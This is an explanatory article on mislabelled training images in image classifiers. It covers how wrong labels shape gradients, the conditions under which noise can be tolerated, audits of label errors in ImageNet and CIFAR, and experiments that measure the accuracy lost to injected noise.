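# Mislabelled training images: what they do to image classifiers, and when adaptive parameters limit the damage

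## What a wrong label does during training

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as dog, cat or truck. It is now usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are set by training on labelled pictures. Some of those labels are wrong. Paid annotators misjudge blurry pictures or confuse similar animals, and developers who take labels from the text around a picture on the web may never check them. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, cites reported error rates of 8% to 38.5% in real-world datasets.

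The given label is the one recorded in the dataset, right or wrong. The true label is the class that careful inspection of the picture supports. Label noise means that some given labels differ from the true ones, and the noise rate is the share of examples whose given label is wrong. A trained network has memorised a wrong label if it predicts that label for a training picture because it trained on the picture with that label. Often, though, the network predicts the true label instead.

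Most experiments on wrong labels use one of four public datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test pictures of handwritten digits. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes it as now more of a sanity check than a benchmark. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 50,000 training and 10,000 test pictures in colour, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes that include dog and cat. CIFAR-100 has the same number of pictures but 100 classes, so each class has 500 training pictures instead of 5,000. ImageNet, in the version that Saxena, Tuzel and DeCoste (2019) used in *Data Parameters*, has 1.28 million training and 50,000 validation pictures in 1,000 classes.

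### From a picture to a gradient step

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called the class score. Scores can be negative or very large, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. The class with the highest score gets the highest probability and becomes the prediction.

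Training usually measures the error in a prediction with cross-entropy loss, which for a single label is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the given label. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The formula doesn't include the true label, so when an image is mislabelled, the loss still falls as the classifier assigns more probability to the wrong label.

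The gradient measures how the loss would change if each score rose slightly. For softmax and cross-entropy, the loss is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the scores, minus the score of the given class. Differentiating the first part with respect to any class score gives that class's probability, and differentiating the second part subtracts 1 for the given class only. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes the resulting gradient on each score as the predicted probability minus the label, which is 1 for the given class and 0 for every other.

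Software carries this difference backwards through the network to find how much each weight contributed to it. It averages these contributions over a small batch of pictures to get the gradient, then moves every weight slightly in the opposite direction. The learning rate controls the size of this step. One pass through the whole training set is called an epoch, and training usually takes many epochs.

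### A dog labelled cat

Suppose a partly trained model sees a picture of a dog and assigns a probability of 0.95 to dog and 0.05 to cat. The table shows what follows if the annotator correctly labelled the picture "dog" or mislabelled it "cat".

| Given label | Loss | Gradient on the dog score | Gradient on the cat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (correct) | 0.05 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Cat (wrong) | 3.0 | +0.95 | −0.95 |

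Training moves against the gradient, so the wrong label lowers the dog score and raises the cat score. This push is 19 times as strong as the opposite push the correct label would have given. The ratio grows as the model improves, reaching 99 to 1 when the model gives dog a probability of 0.99.

The same arithmetic holds in networks of any depth. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) showed in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* that a wrong label affects the gradient only through the term "probability minus label". The wrong label reverses the sign of this term for the true class and for the class wrongly given. The term is unchanged for every other class, because the label entry there is 0 either way.

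Correctly labelled pictures of similar dogs can cancel the effect of a wrong label. Suppose the model gives each of twenty dogs a 0.95 probability of being a dog, and one of them is labelled cat. The wrong label pulls the model towards cat with a strength of 0.95, while the nineteen correct labels each pull it towards dog with a strength of 0.05, which also adds up to 0.95. More generally, if a model had to give one common answer to a group of similar pictures, the pulls would balance where its probabilities matched the frequencies of the given labels in that group. With one dog in twenty labelled cat, the model would therefore still predict dog.

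A large network, by contrast, has enough weights to identify the mislabelled dog picture by incidental details, such as a particular patch of background, and to output "cat" for it without changing its predictions for other dogs. Song and colleagues cite experiments in which deep networks fitted an entire training set at any proportion of corrupted labels. Networks tend to memorise wrong labels late in training, after an early learning phase in which they predict the true label even for many mislabelled pictures.

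### Kinds of label noise

How much the correctly labelled company can help depends on where the errors fall. Researchers describe this with a transition matrix, a table with the probability of each given label for each true label. In the layout that Song and colleagues use, each row is a true class, and the diagonal holds the probabilities that a label survives intact. (Some papers swap rows and columns.)

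Symmetric noise spreads errors evenly over the other classes. At a noise rate of 60% with ten classes, an image of a dog keeps its label with probability 40%, and each of the nine wrong classes receives 60% divided by nine, or about 6.7%. Papers differ in how they count the rate. In the proof by Liu and colleagues, for instance, a random label replaces the original with a fixed probability and may happen to be correct. By that count, replacing 60% of the labels in a ten-class dataset makes only 54% of them wrong.

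In class-dependent noise, the probability of each wrong label depends only on the image's true class. Song and colleagues give the example that people are more likely to confuse a dog with a cat than with a fish. The extreme form is pair noise, in which all mislabelled images of a given class get the same wrong label. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) rates pair noise as harder than symmetric noise because the wrong labels are visually plausible.

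With image-dependent noise, the probability of an error depends on the picture. Annotators may label a clear photograph of a dog correctly every time and a dark, half-hidden one correctly half the time. Each picture has its own transition matrix, so no single matrix can describe the noise. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that both simpler models assume the same error probabilities for every picture in a class, which is false of human annotators. The simpler models persist partly because they are easy to simulate and analyse. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) also defends the class-dependent model as effective in practice, even where the noise may vary from picture to picture.

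### The plurality condition

Correct and wrong labels push a classifier's predictions toward different classes, which suggests that it can tolerate noise only while the true class remains the most common label given to its images, even if that is less than half of the labels. Noise that meets this condition is called "diagonally dominant" or "class-preserving", among other names.

With ten classes and 60% symmetric noise, as before, 40% of dog pictures are still labelled dog, and each of the other labels appears on 6.7% of them. The condition holds comfortably, although most labels are wrong. At the same noise rate, the condition fails if all the wrong labels are cat, because cat then has 60% of the labels and dog has 40%. If the wrong labels are split evenly between cat and deer, each has 30% and the condition holds again.

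*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) gives the tipping points, the noise rates at which the true class stops being the most common label. For symmetric noise with c classes, the tipping point is (c − 1)/c, which is 90% for ten classes and 99.9% for the thousand classes of ImageNet. When the errors from each class spread evenly over only s other classes, it is s/(s + 1). If each class's errors all go to one other class, it is 50%, however many classes the dataset has.

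Beyond the tipping point, the damage cannot be repaired from the labels alone. *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data* (Hu, Li and Yu, 2019) explains that if some other label is at least as probable as the correct one, nothing in the noisy data identifies the correct class. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) gives the example of wolves that annotators label "dog" more often than "wolf". With no other information, a classifier trained on those labels would learn to classify such animals as dogs.

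When noise depends on the image, the condition must hold for each picture, not just on average over the class. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, proved that when every picture has one unambiguous true class, the best possible classifier for the noisy labels agrees with the best one for the true labels if and only if the condition holds at each picture. Suppose one dog in ten is a husky and annotators label every husky as a wolf. Dogs as a class keep 90% of their labels, far above any tipping point, but a classifier trained on these labels will learn that huskies are wolves. Oyen and colleagues saw this kind of damage in small simulations, where accuracy fell significantly at noise rates of just 10% and 20% when they concentrated errors on the examples farthest from any class boundary and always flipped them to the most likely wrong class.

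Ambiguous images require even stricter limits on label noise. A blurry animal might have a 55% chance of being a dog and a 45% chance of being a wolf. If annotators label one dog in five as a wolf and never label a wolf as a dog, such images will be labelled dog 44% of the time and wolf 56% of the time. Wolf becomes the more likely label even though 80% of dogs are labelled correctly. Zhu and colleagues proved that only symmetric noise below its tipping point preserves the most likely class for every possible mix of class probabilities.

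The one estimate from Zhu and colleagues suggests that real annotators rarely break the condition. They took a version of CIFAR-10 with human labels, about 40% of them wrong, and compared simple classifiers fitted to the true labels and to the human labels. From this they conjectured that the most probable class differs between the two for at most 4% of pictures. They used fitted probabilities because nobody had collected enough labels per picture to count directly.

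Even where the condition holds everywhere, it guarantees only that the right answer can be recovered from the labels, not that a particular network will recover it. Zhu and colleagues observed that a large network with all its layers trained on noisy labels lost accuracy at noise levels well below the tipping point, while the accuracy of a simple classifier on top of features learned without those labels barely changed.

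### Three accuracies that are easy to confuse

Clean test accuracy is accuracy on new pictures scored against true labels, which is what most users care about. The other two measurements use the mislabelled pictures in the training set. Accuracy by given label is the share of those pictures for which the model outputs the wrong class recorded in the dataset, so a high value indicates memorisation. Accuracy by true label is the share for which the model outputs the class the picture shows.

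A prediction for a mislabelled image can match the true class, the wrong label, or neither. Liu and colleagues therefore tracked all three outcomes when they trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. A model may rarely repeat the wrong labels simply because it is bad at the task and often predicts some other wrong class.

Neither number determines clean test accuracy. A network can memorise every wrong label in its training set, score zero by true label on those pictures, and still classify most new pictures correctly, because new pictures lack the incidental details it used to recognise the mislabelled ones. Ordinary training accuracy is also misleading. At a noise rate of 40%, a model that predicts the true class of every training picture scores 60% against the given labels, while a model that has memorised every given label scores 100%.

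The same problem arises at test time if the test labels contain errors. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that, under class-dependent noise that meets the plurality condition, a perfect classifier still gets the highest expected score on noisy labels. Noisy test labels can therefore still be useful for ranking models, but they misstate how accurate each model is. The perfect classifier's expected score is 1 minus the noise rate, so it looks 60% accurate when 40% of the test labels are wrong.

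### Adaptive parameters

So far we have assumed that the classifier's weights must fit each wrong label. An adaptive parameter is a separate quantity, also adjusted during training, that can account for the error instead by changing how a given label is explained or weighted.

Adaptive parameters are unrelated to Adam, a widely used training algorithm whose name comes from "adaptive moment estimation". As Kingma and Ba (2014) describe in *Adam*, the algorithm keeps running averages of each ordinary weight's gradient and squared gradient, and uses them to set a separate step size for that weight. It has no quantity that represents a possible labelling error, so the dog labelled cat still contributes its 0.95 to the gradient.

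Hu and colleagues use per-example adaptive parameters. They give each training picture its own trainable number, starting at zero, add it to the network's output for that picture, and train the sum to fit the given label. After training they discard the added numbers and use the network alone. For the dog picture, adding 5.9 to the cat score would raise the combined probability of cat to 0.95. The pull on the network would fall from 0.95 to 0.05, while the network's own scores still favoured dog.

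Saxena and colleagues instead use parameters that change the weight of a label. Each picture, each class, or both get a learnable number that divides the class scores before softmax. Dividing the dog picture's scores by 4 lowers its dog probability to about 0.68 and also divides the gradient by 4, so the gradient from the wrong label drops to about 0.17.

Other adaptive parameters are shared across the whole dataset. Song and colleagues describe a noise layer, a learned transition matrix added on top of the classifier during training and removed before use. *LiLAW* (Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) uses only three learned numbers, which together set the weights of easy, moderate and hard examples.

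None of these quantities depends on the true label. Suppose a picture of a very odd-looking dog is correctly labelled, but the model gives dog 0.05 and cat 0.95. Its loss is 3.0 and its pull is 0.95, the same as for the ordinary dog labelled cat. An adaptive parameter that depended only on those two numbers would discount both pictures equally, so the classifier would learn less from the odd-looking dog, an example it needs.

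## Audits of benchmark datasets: how many labels are wrong

A person has to judge whether a picture is mislabelled or correctly labelled but unusual, and having people re-examine every picture in a large dataset is expensive. Many auditors have therefore used a model to pick out suspicious labels and asked people to check only those.

### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes one way to pick out labels that are likely to be wrong. It needs only the given labels and the predicted probabilities from any classifier that outputs them.

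The probabilities for a picture must come from a model that did not train on it, since a model may have memorised the wrong labels in its training data. The auditor can split the dataset into four parts, train a model on three, record its probabilities for the fourth, and repeat, holding out a different part each time, until every picture has out-of-sample probabilities.

Each class then gets its own threshold, the average probability that the model assigns to that class across all pictures given that label. If pictures labelled dog receive an average dog probability of 0.8, the threshold for dog is 0.8. Models are often more confident about some classes than others, so a single threshold would assign too many pictures to the high-confidence classes.

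The next step is to count confident disagreements. A picture counts as a likely member of a class if its probability for that class reaches the class's threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, it goes to the class with the highest probability. Suppose the thresholds are 0.8 for dog and 0.6 for cat. A picture labelled cat that scores 0.85 for dog and 0.10 for cat counts as a dog mislabelled as a cat. If it scores 0.70 for dog and 0.25 for cat, it reaches neither threshold and is not counted, even though dog has the highest probability.

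Finally, the auditor scales the counts to make up for the pictures left out of them. For example, if 1,000 pictures are labelled cat and the count finds 720 likely cats and 80 likely dogs among them, scaling to 1,000 gives 900 cats and 100 dogs. Repeating this for every label gives an estimate of how many pictures have each combination of given and true label, and therefore of the noise rate.

Northcutt and colleagues proved that the count can find exactly the mislabelled pictures, but only under strong assumptions. The chance of each wrong label must depend only on the picture's true class, and pictures of a class must be more likely to receive that class's label than pictures of any other class are. The model's probabilities may be inaccurate, as long as the errors don't put them on the wrong side of a threshold. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the training labels deliberately changed,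 the method found 86% of the errors, and about a third of the pictures it flagged had correct labels.

### The 2021 audit of ten test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller applied confident learning to ten well-known test sets, six of images, three of text and one of audio. They used it to estimate the number of errors in each set, then flagged that many examples, choosing those where the probability of the given label fell furthest below that of the most probable other label.

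They then showed the flagged examples to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For two very large datasets, they checked only a sample. Five workers judged whether each example showed the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. An example counted as an error if fewer than three of the five chose the given label. These are the results for the four image datasets introduced earlier.

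| Test set | Pictures | Flagged | Confirmed as errors | Share of all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet (validation) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |

The average label error rate across all ten datasets was 3.3%. The highest rate, about 10%, was in QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million sketches. Both figures are lower bounds, because nobody checked the labels the model had not flagged.

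Workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average, but only 15% on MNIST and 20% on CIFAR-10. Some of the false alarms were correctly labelled but unusual pictures, such as a runway seen from inside a cockpit, labelled "airplane", or a close-up of part of an antique sewing machine. A classifier can reasonably assign a low probability to the correct label for such pictures, as with the odd-looking dog in the previous section.

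### ReImageNet

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet's creators searched the web for each class name, showed the results to paid workers and asked which pictures contained that class. The workers did not choose between classes and did not know what the other classes were, so they were likely to accept a look-alike from another class. For example, someone checking pictures of one terrier breed had little reason to reject a similar breed, and ImageNet has 24 terrier breeds.

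In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) reversed this procedure by having people label all 50,000 validation pictures from scratch. They published the result as ReImageNet in August 2026. They recruited and trained the seven annotators themselves. None was a specialist in the subjects of the pictures, though the team included dog and car enthusiasts. Each annotator typically worked on about seven related classes at a time, which made look-alikes easier to compare.

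Before labelling, the annotators studied the pictures in each class and wrote a working definition for each class, because the official names often don't match the pictures. The class "tiger cat", for instance, contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. The annotators then drew a box around every object from any of the 1,000 classes that they noticed on first viewing. Software suggested up to 20 classes per picture and some possible boxes, which they could accept or ignore.

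Even trained annotators made mistakes. When Volkov and colleagues asked them to reconsider difficult pictures that they had labelled differently from the multimodal language model GPT-4o, the annotators accepted the model's answer about half the time. The team therefore began a second pass, with suggestions from such models on screen. This pass was unfinished when the team published, but they expected it to make only minor changes.

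ReImageNet gives 33.3% of the pictures several valid labels. About 12% of the original labels are wrong: 2,763 pictures have a single valid label that differs from the original, 1,387 have several valid labels that do not include the original, and 1,886 (3.8% of all pictures) contain nothing from any ImageNet class. Some errors are obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier", but others take expertise to spot. One picture labelled as a Saharan horned viper shows a sidewinder, a nearly identical American snake, and the team confirmed this only by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

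Model accuracy rose under the new labels, with a prediction counted as correct if it matched any valid label. On images with at least one valid label, three multimodal language models gained 5 to 6 percentage points. GPT-5.4, for example, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. Models that Volkov and colleagues class as supervised gained at most 1.2 points, and the most accurate of them, EVA-02, rose from 91.33% to 91.38%.

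### Why the estimates differ

Of the same 50,000 ImageNet pictures, at least 6% have wrong labels according to the 2021 audit, and about 12% according to ReImageNet. The 2021 audit also gives a third figure, about 20%. To see what confident learning had missed, experts reviewed 1,934 pictures, spending about a minute on each label, compared with five seconds for the Mechanical Turk workers. They found a problem with 16% of the pictures that the model had not flagged. Unflagged pictures made up 89% of the dataset, so the missed errors came to about 14% of all pictures, on top of the 6% already confirmed.

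Much of the gap between 20% and 12% arises because the two studies treat pictures of several things differently. ReImageNet counts the label "desk" as correct if the picture shows a desk and a computer mouse. The 2021 audit counted such a label as an error if most reviewers chose "both". These cases make up 597 of the 2,916 errors that workers confirmed in ImageNet, and more than half of the problems that experts found among the unflagged pictures. Without them, the experts' percentages imply that roughly 9% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong, much closer to ReImageNet's 12%.

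Auditors also disagree about how many pictures have several valid labels, because they differ on which objects to include. ReaL, an earlier relabelling of the validation set, found several labels on 14.9% of pictures, and Tsipras and colleagues found them on about 22% of a 10,000-picture sample. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure of 33.3% to their original aim of labelling every visible object, which they dropped after noticing that the labels had come to depend on how far each annotator zoomed in. The choice of classes also affects the figure. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports the same group's partial relabelling, which covered 625 classes and found several labels on roughly 40% of pictures.

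Pictures with several valid labels affect accuracy scores even when their given labels are correct, because ordinary scoring accepts only one answer. Models score 11 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2, a test set built to replicate the ImageNet validation set, than on the original. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested 315 models in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* and found that the gap shrinks substantially when scoring accounts for all valid labels. They attribute much of the apparent drop to ImageNetV2's larger share of multi-label pictures.

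The search method also affects which errors an audit finds. Confident learning cannot flag a wrong label that the model confidently predicts. The ReaL project asked people to accept or reject candidate classes generated by models, so it could miss objects whose classes were not among the candidates. ReImageNet's annotators could label anything they noticed, but they were not experts, and the suggestions on screen may have influenced them.

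*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares two relabellings of ImageNet, ReaL and ReImageNet, picture by picture. They agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the pictures. Both mark the label as wrong for 3,008 pictures, about 6% of those compared. Another 2,402 labels are wrong only according to ReImageNet, and 4,448 only according to ReaL. In total, about 20% of the pictures have a label that at least one relabelling marks as wrong. Any noise rate given for ImageNet therefore depends heavily on whose judgement is used as the true label.

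### Pictures that every classifier gets "wrong"

Researchers often build difficult test sets by keeping only the pictures that existing models fail on. Guo calls this a failure screen and points out that a model also "fails" when it is right and the label is wrong. To measure how often this happens, Guo ran 103 public classifiers on ImageNet's validation pictures and used ReImageNet as the reference. Guo counted 11.1% of the original labels as wrong, after leaving out the 2% of pictures with an uncertain annotation.

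The share of wrong labels rose steadily as the screen became stricter. Of the pictures that ResNet-50, a standard network, got wrong, 28% had wrong labels. Guo then kept only the pictures that all 66 supervised classifiers got wrong, which left 1,892. Of the 1,833 with a definite verdict in ReImageNet, 61% have a wrong label, and another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects.

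For 71% of the pictures with a definite verdict, at least one of the 66 classifiers predicted a class that ReImageNet's annotators had found in the picture. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier recognised, which is the kind of picture that belongs in a difficult test set.

None of the 66 classifiers had trained on these pictures, so none could have memorised their labels. When one of them named an object that was present but missing from the label, it must have interpreted the visual content using what it had learned from other pictures. Classifiers trained on ImageNet's imperfect labels can therefore give a better answer than the recorded one. They may not do so for mislabelled pictures they have trained on, because they could have memorised those labels.

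The 71% figure counts a picture if any of the 66 classifiers gave a correct answer, so it does not mean that a typical classifier was right. It also leaves out every picture for which even one classifier predicted the recorded label, because the strictest screen discards them. Guo's numbers imply that these were about four-fifths of all the wrongly labelled pictures.

Individual classifiers often repeat wrong labels. The median ImageNet classifier in Guo's study predicted the recorded label on 47% of the wrongly labelled pictures. Some of these matches may be due to errors in ReImageNet, and others to ordinary confusion between look-alikes. A model that can't tell a sidewinder from a horned viper will sometimes give the wrong name without having learned anything from labelling errors. But a classifier could also learn the error if the same search engine and checking procedure put many sidewinders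 into the horned viper class in the training set.

Selecting pictures that a model gets wrong can also raise the share of wrong labels in published benchmarks. ImageNet-Hard kept pictures that one model had failed to classify correctly in any of 324 zoomed crops. Guo found that 32% of the pictures ImageNet-Hard took from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. ImageNet-A was also screened for model failures, but people then selected clear pictures of single objects. In a sample from it, one human annotator judged about 10% of the labels wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself.

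Guo took the most common of about 50 human votes as the true label for each CIFAR-10 test image. By that measure, only 0.8% of the test labels are wrong. But seven of the 13 images left after one of the strictest screens were mislabelled.

### Model rankings under corrected labels

Any classifiers that have learned the habits of ImageNet's labellers should rank lower once the test labels are corrected. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller checked for this in their 2021 audit by comparing 34 pre-trained ImageNet models. The overall ranking hardly changed when they removed the mislabelled images from the validation set.

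The ranking of the models did change on the 1,428 pictures for which workers had agreed on a replacement label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first with the original labels but 29th with the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggested that larger models may reproduce systematic labelling errors more closely, while smaller models lack the capacity to do so.

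They also estimated how common such pictures would have to be to change the overall ranking. The 1,428 pictures make up 2.9% of the test set once errors without an agreed correction are removed. The researchers raised this share by discarding other pictures at random, to simulate a noisier test set. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on corrected labels once the share reached 9%, an increase of about six percentage points. On CIFAR-10, VGG-11 overtook the larger VGG-19 after an increase of about five points.

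This simulation assumes that noisier datasets contain more errors of the same kind. It also reuses models trained on the original data, so it can't show which network would do better after training on noisier labels.

The selection of pictures may also have favoured some models. The researchers used a ResNet-50 to flag ImageNet's errors, and a picture counted as correctable only if workers agreed with the label that model suggested. ResNet-50's rise to second place on these pictures is therefore unsurprising, and ResNet-18, which has a similar design, may have benefited in the same way. For CIFAR-10, the researchers flagged errors with a VGG network, which is similar in design to VGG-11.

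ReImageNet avoids this selection problem because people relabelled every picture. Results from Volkov and colleagues show a similar reversal there for six of their ten models. The last column covers the 2,763 pictures whose only valid label differs from the original.

| Model | Type | Accuracy on original labels | Accuracy on corrected labels where the original was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Supervised | 91.3% | 35.6% |
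| EfficientNet-L2 | Supervised | 89.8% | 36.3% |
| SigLIP2-g | Image–text model | 86.7% | 42.6% |
| SigLIP | Image–text model | 84.9% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.5% | 46.1% |
| Gemma 4 | Multimodal language model | 69.5% | 45.9% |

EVA-02 was the most accurate of the ten models on the original labels and the least accurate on these 2,763 pictures. Size does not explain the pattern. Qwen3-VL, a language model far larger than the ImageNet classifiers at 235 billion weights, scored 45.7% on the same pictures. How closely a model's training tied it to ImageNet's labels seems to matter more. But part of the difference may come from the suggestions annotators saw on screen. These came from image–text models and later from multimodal language models, which may share some errors with the models in the lower rows.

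EVA-02 predicted the wrong original label on at least a third of the 4,150 pictures that have a valid label but were originally mislabelled. On about 1,400 of these pictures, another third, it predicted a valid class, so those answers changed from incorrect to correct under the new labels. Its total number of correct answers rose by only about 25, so at least 1,370 other answers must have changed from correct to incorrect. That could happen only where its prediction had matched a wrong original label.

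Tsipras and colleagues found a clearer case of models learning a labelling habit. When a picture shows a soldier in a pickelhaube, the spiked German helmet, people tend to name the military uniform as the main object, but the label in ImageNet is "pickelhaube", and models predict that too. They have probably learned that pictures labelled "pickelhaube" often contain uniforms, while pictures labelled "military uniform" rarely contain the helmet. Both labels are valid here, but a model could learn a consistent labelling mistake in the same way.

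The 2021 audit discusses three possible causes of the reversal but does not establish any of them. Large models may fit the errors in the training labels, researchers may have tuned those models to a validation set with the same errors, or correcting the labels may make the test differ more from the training data.

Wrong labels have little effect on overall rankings when they make up a small part of the test. The effect was modest even on ImageNet-Hard, where wrong labels are common. Guo rescored 103 models on the ImageNet-Hard pictures that came from ImageNet, counting an answer as correct only if ReImageNet's annotators had found that class in the picture. The top ten models moved by at most two places.

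### From test labels to training labels

Most of these audits examined test or validation images, but only wrong labels in the training set can affect what a model learns. Tsipras and colleagues argue that the validation set is enough to reveal ImageNet's systematic problems, because ImageNet's creators built the training and validation sets by the same procedure. Volkov and colleagues are more cautious, citing evidence that the contents of some classes differ between the two sets and making no claims about the training labels.

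The 2019 paper on confident learning examined ImageNet's training set. Northcutt and colleagues inspected a random sample of 500 pictures flagged by the method and judged that 58% had a real problem, which could be a wrong label, several valid labels or an overlap between classes. The 58% is not a noise rate for the whole training set, because the sample contained only flagged pictures.

The flagged pictures clustered in a few pairs of classes. The method counted 645 pictures labelled "projectile" as missiles, 433 labelled "missile" as projectiles, and 539 labelled "tub" as bathtubs. ImageNet also has two classes called "maillot", a type of swimsuit, and the method counted 417 pictures from one as belonging to the other. In many of these cases both labels are defensible. A missile, for example, is a projectile.

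An average ImageNet class has about 1,280 training pictures, so 645 pictures is about half a class. Some classes may therefore be close to the point where the true class is no longer the most common label, even if the noise rate over the whole dataset is low.

Northcutt and colleagues also trained networks without the flagged pictures. Removing up to about 10% of the training set this way slightly improved accuracy on average, while removing the same number of pictures at random generally gave worse results. They measured accuracy against the original validation labels, so a network that had stopped repeating a common labelling error could have scored lower as a result.

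People have relabelled the CIFAR training images, so researchers can test directly how naturally occurring label errors affect training. On ImageNet, researchers who want to know exactly which training labels are wrong usually have to corrupt them on purpose.

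## Experiments that inject wrong labels: how much accuracy is lost

In these experiments, researchers take a dataset whose labels they treat as correct and change a chosen share of the training labels. They train a classifier as usual and measure its accuracy on test images whose labels they left alone. They know which labels they changed, and they can train the same network on the same images while varying the share of changed labels. If test accuracy falls, the changed labels are the likely cause.

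These experiments have three limitations. The original labels already contain errors, as the audits found. Researchers also decide where the added errors fall, and they often choose symmetric noise, which is unlike the mistakes human annotators make. Replacing a correct label with a wrong one also leaves fewer correct labels to train on, and either the added error or the lost label could lower accuracy.

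### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave every CIFAR-10 training picture a random class and trained several standard networks with the usual settings. One was a small version of Inception, a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture. It fitted 100% of the random labels but scored 9.8% on the test set, no better than guessing. When trained on the true labels, it also fitted the whole training set, but scored 85.8% on the test set.

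A larger version, Inception V3, fitted 95.2% of the random labels on ImageNet. Training took longer than with true labels, but only by a small constant factor. The network still fitted about 90% with regularisation, a group of techniques meant to stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. But AlexNet, an older convolutional network, failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 when it was trained with a form of regularisation that penalises large weights.

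Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n examples, each described by d numbers. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures of 3,072 numbers each, that is about 103,000 weights, compared with 1.65 million in the small Inception network.

These results ruled out the idea that networks do well on new pictures because they lack the capacity to memorise. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out that the results do not mean networks cannot generalise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily as the share of randomised labels increased. The networks had learned what they could from the correct labels while also memorising the wrong ones.

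### A hundred random labels for every correct one

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept all the correctly labelled examples and added randomly labelled ones. On MNIST, a four-layer convolutional network trained with 100 random labels for every correct one reached 91% accuracy on correctly labelled test images. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer network reached 85% with ten random labels per correct one. On ImageNet, with five random labels per correct one, an 18-layer network had the true class among its top five predictions for 70% of test images.

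This is consistent with the 9.8% that Zhang and colleagues measured, because Rolnick and colleagues' noise left the correct label more common than any other. When all labels are random, each of the ten labels is equally common on pictures of dogs, so the labels carry no information about what a dog looks like. In the most extreme MNIST test, pictures of a 3 had the label 3 about 10.9% of the time and each other digit 9.9% of the time. A network can detect that one-percentage-point difference with enough examples.

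The number of correct labels matters too. If Rolnick and colleagues had mixed labels in the same proportions but kept MNIST at its usual 60,000 training images, only about 600 would have had a guaranteed correct label. Their results suggest that this would have been far too few. To reach 90% accuracy, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. The number needed rose slightly faster than the ratio of random to correct labels. More data beyond that helped little.

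Repeated pictures could also have made memorisation harder. Rolnick and colleagues reused pictures for the random labels, so one picture could appear many times with different labels, and no classifier can fit contradictory labels for identical pictures. Starting with 2,500 correctly labelled MNIST pictures, they compared reused pictures with new ones and found almost the same accuracy. They didn't run this check on other datasets, and repetition may have helped more on harder ones.

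### Batch size and learning rate

Random labels partly cancel out because they pull the network in different directions. Suppose an untrained network gives each of ten digits a probability of 0.1. A correct label then pulls the true digit's score up with a strength of 0.9. With 100 random labels for every correct one, the average pull is 0.9 divided by 101, or about 0.009, which is much weaker but still towards the true digit.

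A single batch may not reflect this average. In a batch of 128 examples, only one or two would have a guaranteed correct label, so the effect of the random labels could easily outweigh theirs. Larger batches cancel more of the randomness, and Rolnick and colleagues found that accuracy on noisy MNIST improved as they raised the batch size from 32 to 256. When they simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the random labels with their exact average effect, accuracy did not fall as the noise increased.

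Lower learning rates also helped. On CIFAR-10, the best learning rate fell as noise increased, and the rate that worked best on clean labels made training unstable on noisy ones. With a lower rate, one misleading batch changes the weights less. In most experiments, the researchers reported the best result from several learning rates at each noise level, so keeping the usual settings might give lower accuracy.

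### How accuracy falls as noise rises

Most experiments keep the number of images fixed, so each added error removes a correct label. *Robust Training under Label Noise by Over-parameterization* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) reports a series of such experiments using ordinary cross-entropy training on ResNet-34, a 34-layer network. The noise was symmetric, and every changed label was wrong. The table shows average clean test accuracy over five runs.

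| Training labels made wrong | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86.3% | 51.4% |
| 40% | 82.7% | 45.2% |
| 60% | 76.2% | 36.3% |
| 80% | 59.3% | 20.2% |

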